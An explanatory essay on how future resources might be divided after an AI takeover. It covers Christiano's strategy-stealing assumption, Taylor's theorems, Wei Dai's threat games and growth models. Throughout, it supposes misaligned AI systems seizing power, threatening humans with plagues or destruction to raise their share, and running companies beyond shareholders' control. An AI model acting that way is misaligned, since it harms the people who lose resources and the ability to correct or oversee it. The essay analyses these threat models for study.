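# Who ends up controlling future resources after an AI takeover: the models and what they assume

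## What is divided, among whom, and what counts as control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's future and leave humans without the power to change it. Most writing on the subject is about how likely this is. Who would hold what afterwards is a separate question. The AI systems might end up with everything, or humans might keep the Earth, a slice of the economy, or whatever they could bargain for. Each of these expectations depends on a distribution model, which is a rule that turns the parties' starting positions into final shares of everything there is to divide. Authors often leave the rule unstated, and two people who agree on every fact about AI can reach opposite conclusions because they assume different rules. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so nearly all the evidence is theory and argument.

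### Takeover by AI systems, and by people who use them

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He excludes cases where a group of humans seizes power with the help of AI, or where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer shape it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar, slow route in an abstract reproduced in the essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Humans lose influence step by step as machines become the more competitive choice for labour and decision making, without any AI system having to plan a seizure. The wider definition of takeover includes this route if AI systems end up in control and humans cannot reverse it. That definition suits questions about final shares better than Bales's, because two worlds can reach the same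 division by different routes.

If the leaders of an AI company use obedient AI systems to seize a country, the leaders rather than the AI control what is seized. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* treats this kind of human takeover as a separate outcome from AI takeover and tentatively argues that it could be worse, partly because current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. A takeover model with only two parties, "humans" and "AI", cannot represent a human takeover, because it would count the result as a win for humans even though nearly all humans had lost.

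A human coup that relies on AI could turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues, without offering data, that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other people to keep the systems in check. That would give misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended) an easy opportunity to seize power for themselves.

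Bales thinks the quick argument that a gain in power for AI means a loss for humans conflates two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and when someone holds it illegitimately, someone else is subject to it. Power-to is the capacity to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. Concluding that humans would lose requires a further premise, for instance that the AI systems want resources without limit and that easily acquired resources are finite.

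Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the means to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is losing influence over where civilisation goes. One of his cases shows how the third can occur without the other two. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth might live well and take orders from nobody, but still have no say in nearly everything that happens. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about humans, or because humans have weapons that make the planet not worth taking.

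He does not claim that any of this is likely. His paper ends by listing ten claims that bear on whether disempowerment would be radical, including that some AI systems will have long-term, large-scale goals and that force will serve these systems better than trade. He calls the existing arguments for such claims speculative.

### Owning, controlling and benefiting

The pool is everything a model divides, meaning present wealth plus all resources that someone could later reach. A claimant is an agent or group to which a model can assign part of the pool. A claimant's share is the fraction of the pool it controls. A claimant controls a resource if it can decide what the resource is used for, even if someone else holds legal title to it.

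The last definition matters because people who own a resource today usually also control it and benefit from it, and that may not remain true. Suppose a woman owns a tenth of a company in which AI systems do all the work, set the strategy, sign the contracts and prepare the accounts. She benefits as long as the company pays dividends. If she and the other shareholders could replace the management and enforce their decision, they have only delegated control, as shareholders do now. But if every available replacement is an AI system of the same kind, and the bank, the share registry and the courts run on such systems too, a vote to dismiss the management may change nothing. If the management then stops the dividends and spends all the earnings on its own projects, she still owns a tenth of the company but neither controls it nor benefits from it. This could happen without any theft or any change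 in the record of legal ownership.

Distance strains the idea of control in another way. The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so a signal sent today can cover only a limited distance even in infinite time. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts this limit at about 16.6 billion light years, measured on the scale of the universe today. Call it $R_{max}$. Settlers who travel outward at a constant fraction $v$ of the speed of light use up part of this distance budget on the journey, and every signal between the colony and home uses up more. A colony at distance $R_n$ that can exchange exactly $n$ signals with home satisfies

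$$\frac{R_n}{v} + nR_n = R_{max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_n = \frac{vR_{max}}{1+vn}.$$

Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction of the final territory that lies within $R_n$ is $1/(1+vn)^3$. If settlers travel at close to the speed of light, only one eighth of the territory can send even one signal home ($n = 1$). At 26% of light speed, about half can.

To control most of a pool this large, a claimant has to choose what the departing craft will do and build them so that they or their successors still do it billions of years later, because it cannot give them orders from Earth. If the colonists' values drift far enough in the meantime, it becomes doubtful whether the original claimant still holds the share or a new one has replaced it.

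### The choices inside a distribution model

Anyone modeling how future resources are divided has to decide which resources to include, who can claim a share, what rule sets the shares, and when the division becomes final.

The resources to be divided can range from the world's present wealth to what Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe, meaning every place that an action taken on Earth now could ever influence. He estimates that this region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. These are upper limits that assume travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the reachable volume is a thousandth as large. The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, and a different kind of dark energy could change them a great deal.

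Writers on AI often use a lower count. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion reachable galaxies, citing Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which argued that a civilisation able to settle its own galaxy could launch probes towards every other reachable galaxy with modest resources. The forum page *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* puts the number at 4.13 billion for probes at 99% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Speed alone does not explain the gap between 4 billion and 20 billion, because a craft travelling at a constant 99% of light speed, as Ord assumes constant speed, would still reach 97% of his volume. Ord also uses a 2016 estimate of galaxy density, which is newer than the 2013 count. The fivefold difference matters little to most arguments about shares, because shares are fractions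 of the total.

The choice of claimants can determine the answer before any rule for dividing resources is applied. "Humanity" might mean the people alive today, the states and companies that act for some of them, or all their descendants. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a broad version of the last definition. Its "future of humanity" includes all minds that develop out of present human civilisation, even if few of them are biological humans, but excludes alien AI systems unless that future would endorse them on reflection. A galaxy full of digital minds could therefore count as a human success under this definition, but would be a total loss to someone who counts only biological humans. It can also be unclear how to count AI claimants, since a thousand systems with different goals might act as one claimant or as a thousand.

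Models differ most in the rule they use to divide resources. The rule might be based on present wealth, military strength, bargaining position or date of arrival, and it may treat owned and unclaimed resources differently.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity's chance to secure more than a sliver of future resources lies in the transitional period, while AI systems still lack an overwhelming advantage. There is no such physical deadline. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, so a delay of a million years would put around 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years around 20%. If the division has to happen early, the reason must be rivalry between claimants. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar comparison and concludes that waiting even 1,000 years to build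 advanced AI would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's share from almost nothing to something large.

Once all four are settled, a model yields a list of shares, but two readers who accept the model and its output can still disagree about whether the result is a catastrophe, because they may value the shares differently. Suppose humans end up with 1% of the reachable galaxies. That is far more than enough for someone who cares mainly about good lives for the people alive today, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would conclude that 99% of what mattered has gone to others. Bales raises a version of this point when he asks whether morality is itself insatiable, in the sense of requiring vast resources wherever they are available.

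### A toy world

The models are easier to compare with an invented example, a pool of 100 units. Three claimants divide the 1 unit that is owned today. The other 99 are unclaimed, which means that nobody owns or controls them yet.

| Part of the pool | Who holds it | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Owned today | A, a misaligned AI | 0.01 |
| Owned today | B, a small group that controls AI companies | 0.09 |
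| Owned today | C, everyone else | 0.90 |
| Unclaimed | Nobody | 99.00 |

None of these numbers is a measurement, and the unclaimed part is far too small. Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, while a civilisation that had filled the affectable universe would control roughly $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts. On that measure, about $3 \times 10^{-34}$ of the whole is in use today. With realistic proportions, the shares of A, B and C would all round to zero, so the toy world gives the present economy one unit in a hundred to keep it visible.

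Even so, in this example A's final share depends far more on the unclaimed units than on what B and C own. If A takes everything B and C own and nothing else, it gains 0.99 units and ends with 1% of the pool. If A instead takes all the unclaimed units and nothing from B or C, it ends with 99.01%, and B and C are as rich as they were before. A model that tracks only transfers of existing property can therefore miss almost all of the outcome.

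A's starting row also depends on whether it counts control or legal title. Suppose half of C's wealth is shares in companies that A runs and shareholders can no longer take back. C still has legal title to 0.90 units but controls only 0.45, and A controls 0.46. If the unclaimed units later go to claimants in proportion to what they control today, counting control instead of title raises A's final share from 1% to 46%.

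The main families of models supply the missing rule differently. In models where shares persist, each claimant's fraction of the owned unit becomes its fraction of the whole pool. These models usually rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence, a human group of similar size has an equally effective one. In growth models, claimants who save more or earn higher returns increase their share without taking anything from the others. In models of force, owners keep property only as long as they can defend it. In bargaining models, the parties agree on a split, and how much each can demand depends on what it would get if the talks failed. In models of claiming, the 99 unclaimed units go to whoever reaches them first or holds a right to them under an earlier agreement.

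## Models in which each group keeps its starting share

In the simplest distribution model, each group keeps the share of resources it has today. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known argument for this model. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, all 100 parties should expect to end up with equal influence. Humans should then expect 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They might get more, because a large majority can also stop a small minority from doing harm.

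### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* takes its title from the premise that a human group can match any strategy open to an AI of similar size. The group has to match the AI in flexible influence, which its holders can decide later how to use. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need money, energy and computers that they can use for many purposes, whereas an AI that wants paperclips knows from the start what its resources are for.

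The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric two-player games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same winning strategy. The first player doesn't need to watch the opponent to do this. Similarly, Christiano imagines an aligned AI (one that tries to do what its users want) using a procedure for finding plans that is as good as a misaligned AI's, rather than spying on the misaligned AI and imitating it.

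Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Alliances are harder. If a claimant gains by working mainly with others who share its values, a rival can do the same only if its own values are at least as common, so only a majority can copy the other side's alliances. Some strategies may be impossible to copy. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, one faction may have procedural tricks that happen to favour its values, and the others can at best keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

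The argument also assumes that the total amount of resources does not depend much on what anyone does. Christiano thinks this is roughly true, because present decisions shift the start of space settlement by decades, while the stars change over far longer periods. Ord's estimate of how slowly the reachable universe shrinks also supports this assumption. On this view, present decisions affect the long run mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, or by causing extinction.

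Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption and that it "isn't really true". He treats it as a good enough approximation to reason from, then asks how large each departure from it is. The assumption is useful to him because it reduces what alignment research has to achieve. An AI system would only have to keep its users competitive until they had worked out what humanity ultimately wants.

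In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai doubts that an AI that defers to its users can keep up with one that plans freely for its own goal, because users may fail to see which resources will matter. Christiano answers that if users expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful, an AI that serves those users well will gather the same kind. Wei Dai compares the users to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can know that the program is getting into better positions, but her only way to respond is to hand every move to a program of her own that plays only to win.

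### Taylor's theorems

Christiano takes the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for what she calls unit-sum games. In such a game, $n$ players each choose an action from the same set, and some fact $x$ about the world is unknown to them. Player $i$ receives a share $s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of the pool, where

$$s_i \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = 1.$$

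The game is symmetric if rearranging the actions among the players rearranges the shares in the same way and changes nothing else, so no player starts with an advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is the probability distribution from which it draws those actions.

One theorem is that for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any number of players $n$, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can get an expected share of at least $1 - \epsilon$.

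Taylor proves it by constructing the game. Let there be $k$ possible actions, with $k \ge 1/\epsilon$, and let the players who chose the most popular action split the pool equally. The majority coalition picks one action at random and all its members play it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has a $1/k$ chance of having picked the same action, and even then receives at most $2/n$ of the pool, because more than half the players are sharing it. There are at most $n/2$ outsiders, so together they expect at most

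$$\frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{n}{2} = \frac{1}{k} \le \epsilon.$$

In this game, the other players can unite and leave a minority with almost nothing, so no strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game.

Christiano needs Taylor's other result, which can be called the copying theorem. It applies to a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, where $k$ is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other coalitions' policies, this coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever $x$ turns out to be.

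To see why, we can treat all the outsiders as one group of $m$ players. The coalition is at least $k-1$ times as large, so it can form $k-1$ teams of $m$ players each, and any remaining members can do as they like. Each team draws its actions independently from the same distribution as the outsiders, so by symmetry it has the same expected share as they do. Since these $k$ equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, the outsiders expect at most $1/k$ and the coalition gets the rest. Setting $k = 100$ gives Christiano's 99% and 1%.

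The smallest value of $k$ is 2, so the theorem covers only coalitions with at least half the players. A smaller coalition has too few members to copy each of its opponents even once.

The majority does not have to be better organised than the minority, because members of a team coordinate only with each other. It must know the minority's policy, but not the outcome of any random choice the minority makes. Taylor points out that in the real world the best move depends on where a claimant is and what it already has, so the majority would have to copy a general method for turning circumstances into resources. It is not obvious how anyone could infer such a method from a rival's behaviour.

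The theorem is also about expected shares, which can differ greatly from final shares. A proportional model can therefore be exactly right about expected shares even if an AI ends up with everything. Suppose 100 equal teams compete and one of them, chosen at random, takes the whole pool. If humans have 99 teams and an AI has one, the humans' expected share is 99%, but the AI has a 1% chance of taking everything.

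In the toy world of the previous section, A (the misaligned AI) holds 1% of today's wealth, B (the small group that controls AI companies) holds 9%, and C (everyone else) holds 90%. If each 1% of today's wealth counts as one player, C can secure an expected 90 of the 100 units even if A and B ally. B and C together can secure 99. B alone has no such guarantee, and its share depends on whom the others side with.

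### A majority that loses

A majority cannot always secure at least a proportional share, although the copying theorem seems to imply that it can. A reply to Taylor's result showed this with a colour game. Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and the others divide the payments equally. The game is symmetric, and its payoffs always add to zero.

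Let two of the players form a coalition and choose one red and one blue. The other three can respond in two ways:

| The three choose | Payoff to the three | Payoff to the two |
|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | −3 | +3 |
| Two of one colour, one of the other | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The majority loses either way, even if it sees the pair's choices before making its own.

A different assumption about size explains this, not the switch from a unit-sum to a zero-sum game. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns the colour game into a unit-sum game, and the three players still get at most half the pool. Taylor's proof counts only complete copies of the minority within the majority. Three players can form one complete copy of a pair, and the remaining player bears the loss. A coalition with 60% of the players falls short of the two thirds needed for $k = 3$, so the theorem guarantees it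 only one half, which is what it gets.

With more colours and more players, a coalition can have almost two thirds of the players and still be unable to get more than half the pool. The gap between its share of the players and its share of the pool is much smaller when the majority is very large. A coalition with 98.9% of the players can form 89 complete copies of its opponents, which secures it $89/90$ of the pool, or 98.89%.

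The colour game also gives members of the majority a reason to betray each other. Two of the three can form their own pair and choose one red and one blue. Each pair then gains 0.5, and the fifth player loses 1. The human 99% in Christiano's example faces the same risk if some of its groups would do better by abandoning the rest.

### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could break down. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build powerful AI without learning to align it. For example, if powerful systems always ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. A newsletter writer, in a summary posted under the essay, questions for the same reason whether humans would start with most of the resources. The writer agrees that humans who had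 99% of resources, alignment methods that worked and no infighting would probably keep that share, but expects misaligned systems to hold most of the resources if alignment fails.

Institutions can pose a similar problem. If organisations that pursue measurable short-term targets outcompete the rest, those targets gain influence that doesn't come from anyone's values. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than people in the relevant sense.

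Values also drift from one generation to the next. A 16th-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had little means of acting on them. Christiano calls this the most obvious historical failure of strategy-stealing, but he is not very troubled by it. People today are already the product of many handovers between generations, and he sees a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, after which the next handover would be optional.

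**Human fragility and persuasion.** Humans need to stay alive, partly because they have not yet decided what they want. A paperclip-maximising AI can therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. AI systems depend on complicated infrastructure, however, so the advantage could instead lie with humans. Persuasion is another risk. If an aligned AI's goal is whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can redirect the AI by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by cutting off almost all contact with others, but few would accept that.

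Some values may also be easier to spread than others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win people over more easily than a subtle mixture of values. Its supporters could then rely on persuasion more than other groups could. Christiano considers this difference more important than physical fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists.

**Coordination advantages.** AI systems may have goals that are easy to write down, which would help them agree on an explicit compromise and act as one. Humans who want flexible influence need some way to govern what they produce together, and may fail to form 99 coalitions as effective as the AI one. If the AI coalition gets $e$ times as much influence from each unit of resources as humans do, its 1% share becomes $e/(e+99)$, which is about 2% when $e = 2$ and 9% when $e = 10$. Christiano thinks people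 already have tolerable ways of working together and does not expect a large effect.

**Caring about other things than the future.** Humans want to live well now, while a misaligned AI might put everything it has into long-run influence. Suppose the AI holds 1 unit and spends all of it on the future, and humans hold 99 units and spend a fraction $f$ of them. If influence is proportional to spending, then

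$$\text{AI's share} = \frac{1}{1 + 99f}.$$

In Christiano's example humans spend a tenth, so $f = 0.1$ and the AI's share rises from 1% to $1/(1 + 9.9)$, or about 9%. If humans spent only a hundredth, the AI would get just over half. Humans would still own 99% of everything, but they would hold less than half of the resources used to compete for the future, so the copying theorem would not apply to them.

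Christiano regards this as a one-time adjustment. Once the model counts only resources devoted to the long run, each group keeps its share as before, and a human majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers. (If the AI outsaves humans year after year, its share keeps growing, and a growth model is needed.) Wei Dai objects that people might decide on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long run, in which case even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replies that he also worries about people neglecting the long run, and adds that some may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

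The list also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, and that we could affect the future partly by influencing those simulations. Christiano sees no particular reason why this would favour AI.

### Threats, and Wei Dai's toy game

The two remaining items on Christiano's list are bargaining and recklessness. Suppose 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the threat works, their share rises from 1% to 50%. The X-agents cannot make the same threat, because they already have nearly everything and would lose the most if the world were destroyed. Recklessness can have a similar effect without a threat, because an agent that does not care whether the world survives can use risky technologies that others avoid. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the bargaining problem is. He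 thinks recklessness matters less, because deliberate attempts to kill everyone seem more dangerous to him than accidents.

Wei Dai later made the point with a small game in which a tolerant party would be fairly content if its rival won, while an intolerant party would regard its rival's victory as no better than destruction.

| Outcome | Value to the tolerant party | Value to the intolerant party |
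|---|---|---|
| Tolerant party wins | 3 | 0 |
| Intolerant party wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The tolerant party moves first. It can press a button, surrender, or pass the button to its rival. If it presses, it has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If it passes, the rival has the same three options, and pressing gives the rival the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

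The solution comes from working backwards. If the intolerant party receives the button, pressing is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to it, passing is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ and surrendering is worth nothing, so it will press. The tolerant party can foresee this, so passing is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to it, while pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. It therefore surrenders, and the intolerant party wins everything without anyone pressing the button.

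The tolerant party never wins, whichever party moves first. If the intolerant party moves first, it presses the button immediately, because the tolerant party would pass if given the chance and passing is worth only 1.5 to the intolerant party. The tolerant party has the same button, but threatening to press it cannot deter the intolerant party, which values surrender no more than destruction.

Taylor's theorems do not apply here because the values in the table add up to 3, 5 or 0 depending on the outcome. One reply to Wei Dai accepts this but argues that the real situation would be close to unit-sum if alignment were essentially solved. People who care mainly about the long run would then be dividing a nearly fixed stock of resources, with rare exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything it reached. Wei Dai responds that war could destroy much of that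 stock, and that even the possibility of war lets some parties make threats that others cannot. A race to settle space could also waste resources.

He illustrates the race with two players who each own half of one galaxy and burn part of it to compete for a second. If the players burn $c_1$ and $c_2$, player 1 ends up with

$$(0.5 - c_1) + \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

In equilibrium, each player burns 0.25 of a galaxy and ends with 0.75, whereas a peaceful split would have given each a whole galaxy. The race destroys a quarter of the pool, but each player still has half of what is left. The shares change if one player cares less than the other about what it burns. In a variation on Wei Dai's model where player 2 wants only the second galaxy, player 2 burns its entire half of the first. Player 1's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, and player 2 takes 71% of the second galaxy.

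Other participants in the discussion doubt that the race would consume so many resources, since a small fraction of the available energy might be enough to launch probes at close to the highest useful speed. They also expect the parties to negotiate before using up much. Wei Dai replies that successful negotiation does not restore proportional shares. In his button game, the party that fears destruction gives up everything, even though nobody takes a risk and no resources are wasted.

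Another defence is that people mostly use strategy-stealing as a baseline, looking for the reasons it fails in a given case, and few treat it as literally true. One participant counted only two of Christiano's eleven problems as violations of the unit-sum condition, so the game covers a small part of the list, but those two have some of the largest effects on shares.

### When proportional shares are a fair default

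Even if every item on Christiano's list is right, a proportional model can still be a reasonable first estimate for a world in which humans start with a large majority of resources, can align AI about as well as anyone can build it, and can prevent both seizure and credible threats of destruction. AIs in that world could still gain share by being better organised or by devoting more of their resources to the future. An AI coalition that starts with 1% ends up with about 9% if it is ten times as effective as the human coalitions, or if it devotes everything to the future while humans devote a tenth. If humans devote only a hundredth, the AI coalition gets just over half. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if the model counts the resources each side devotes to the future, rather than everything it owns.

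Without working alignment methods, humans cannot use their 99% as effectively as the AI uses its 1%, so their starting share indicates little about their final share. Starting shares also indicate little if one group can profitably threaten destruction, since the threat can raise its share from 1% to half of the pool or more.

After an AI takeover the proportions would probably be reversed, with AI systems holding most resources and humans perhaps 1%. Taylor's theorems do not imply that humans would keep their 1%, because a united majority can leave a minority with almost nothing even in a perfectly symmetric game. To keep any share, humans would need some other protection, such as weapons, an enforceable agreement or AI systems that wanted them to have it.

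## Growth and saving: how shares change without a fight

A starting share of 99% gives no lasting protection if the other 1% grows faster. Shares can change this way even if every claimant keeps all it owns, and everyone may get richer.

### The patience model

The simplest growth model has a single rule. Next year's resources come out of this year's, and whoever controls what goes in controls what comes out. If all owners reinvest everything at the same return, their holdings grow by the same factor and the shares never change. Now let owner $i$ consume a fraction $c_i$ of its holdings each year, and let the economy multiply the rest by $G$. The ratio between two owners' holdings after $t$ years is

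$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)} = \frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)} \left(\frac{1-c_1}{1-c_2}\right)^t.$$

The growth factor $G$ cancels out of the ratio between owners' holdings, so only the difference in their consumption rates changes their shares. Given enough time, the owners who consume the smallest fraction of their holdings end up with nearly everything. If humans start with 99% and consume 2% of their holdings a year, an AI that starts with 1% and consumes nothing holds as much as they do after about 227 years.

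An AI that stole or earned a windfall of 1% of the world's resources in a single year, and then reinvested everything as all the other owners did, would therefore hold 1% for as long as the model applied. If it kept consuming some of its resources while the others reinvested everything, its share would shrink towards zero. The model itself has no windfalls, since every resource in it is the return on an earlier investment. The worry is that the arrival of advanced AI might create windfalls and also bring about an economy in which the model holds from then on.

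The model describes the past badly. Who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on who is rich now, and owners who save nearly everything do not dominate the world economy. A likely reason is that people have been the most valuable resource, and owners cannot control the next generation of people the way they control a field or a mill. If machines did all the work, owners could keep, copy and direct nearly everything productive, and early shares could persist for a very long time, though this is conjecture because no such economy has existed.

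Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a stricter version of the patience result, which the mathematician Frank Ramsey had conjectured. In an economy with a fixed set of households that differ in patience and cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls until it is just high enough for the most patient household to maintain its savings. That return is too low for the others, who spend down their savings and live on wages.

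In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a stream of new people who arrive with no wealth, and find that less patient agents can then keep some capital in the long run. This offers little reassurance about a fully automated economy, where people who start with nothing would have no wages to save from.

### A gap between two growth rates

Saving is one reason why holdings grow at different rates, and better investments are another. Whatever the cause, take a group that starts with share $s_0$ and grows at a constant rate $g_1$, while everyone else grows at $g_2$ (both compounded continuously). The group's share at time $t$ is

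$$s(t) = \frac{s_0 e^{g_1 t}}{s_0 e^{g_1 t} + (1-s_0)e^{g_2 t}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-s_0}{s_0}\, e^{-(g_1-g_2)t}}.$$

It reaches one half when the exponential has cancelled the initial disadvantage. For a group that starts with 1% and grows 10 percentage points a year faster, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.10} \approx 46 \text{ years}.$$

The time needed is inversely proportional to the gap:

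| Growth advantage | 1% becomes 10% | 1% becomes 50% | 1% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 240 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 10 points a year | 24 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 100 points a year | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |

The slower group can get richer even as its share falls. If it grows at 3% a year, it is about four times as rich after 46 years, although its share of the total has fallen from 99% to half. In the toy world, A (the misaligned AI) would come to own as much as B and C combined without taking any of their 0.99 units. If the 99 unclaimed units were then divided in proportion to existing holdings, A would get half of them instead of 1%.

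A small difference in saving rates produces a large difference in growth rates when returns are high. Suppose A reinvests all its income and everyone else reinvests 90% of theirs. At a 5% return, A's wealth grows at 5% a year and everyone else's at 4.5%, so A needs about 920 years to reach half of the total. At a 100% return, the growth rates are 100% and 90%, and A needs 46 years.

Growth at a constant rate must eventually stop, which limits how much a faster-growing claimant can gain. The Sun gives off roughly 30 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. If growth ended once the claimants together used all of the Sun's output, a group that began with 1% would reach half by then only if its growth rate was at least about 15% higher than everyone else's, such as 11.5% a year against 10%. The same holds for 2.3% against 2%, because slower growth also leaves more time before the limit.

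### When size itself speeds up growth

The discussion so far has assumed that a claimant's growth rate does not depend on its size. If larger claimants grow faster, a lead in size can keep widening. Growth per head in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, but over ten thousand years the growth of world output has accelerated greatly. Davidson (2021) explains both facts in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. For most of history, more output led to more people as well as more tools and ideas, so every input to production grew with output. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, and labour stopped growing in response to output. AI that could do all human work would restore the link, since output could buy more machine workers.

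Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) draws out what this would mean for shares. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its own output $Y$, so that $dY/dt = kY^2$. Then

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}.$$

Let a larger economy $L$ and a smaller one $S$ follow this curve with the same $k$, without trading or copying each other's technology. Since $1/Y$ falls by $k$ each year in both, the difference $1/S - 1/L$ never changes. It follows that when the larger economy has grown to $M$ times its original size,

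$$\frac{L}{S} = 1 + M\left(\frac{L_0}{S_0} - 1\right).$$

As $M$ increases without limit, the larger economy's share tends to 100%, however narrow its lead was.

| Growth of the larger economy | Share if it starts at 60% | Share if it starts at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 86% | 58% |
| 100 times | 98% | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 99.8% | 98% |

Output in the formula becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible in a real economy, so the curve can only describe a period of growth before physical limits take hold. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

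A claimant that starts small is less likely to win in this model than in the constant-rate one, where any lasting advantage in growth rate is enough. With equal $k$, a 1% holder would start with a growth rate 99 times lower than that of a united 99%, so it can only win if its $k$ is more than 99 times theirs. An AI that relied on this route would need to be much better at turning output into growth, or to face opponents who did not form a single economy.

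Trade complicates this because countries that trade freely grow as a single unit, so the contest is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is within reach, because the United States and its allies already have more than half, and because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Breaking off trade would reduce output, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, shares would stay the same, and the leader could also withdraw gradually.

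Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can imitate technology that a leader has to invent, and once both have the same technology, the leader no longer grows faster. Forethought expects a good deal of copying even if American companies lead in AI, because their systems would be most useful when combined with factories and workers elsewhere. An American AI might, for example, teach German workers to build better robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less technology to leak, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets and human spies won't be able to join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone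 else if it had a head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Limits to technology help followers, because a leader that has discovered everything useful stops pulling ahead. The others then catch up, unless the leader has used its lead to secure resources they cannot get, for instance in space.

A winning bloc might also split. If 51 people out of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who foresees this has a reason not to start. Forethought doubts this would deter a bloc that shared an ideology or could make binding commitments, and a single country's government could stop its own parts from breaking away.

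A company is the more relevant case for an AI takeover, because an AI system might come to run one. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires \$1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about \$400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's machines doubled every month, it would have \$512 trillion after nine months. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year right after AI can do all human work, which would leave the company far behind the rest of the world. It later called rapid doubling more plausible if AI first improves its own software very quickly. It still thinks a company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world this way, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

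### Who owns the capital after full automation

In most forecasts of this kind, the owners are human. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) examine the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no human workers would remove this constraint. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would then approach 100%, and inequality would grow as Piketty described.

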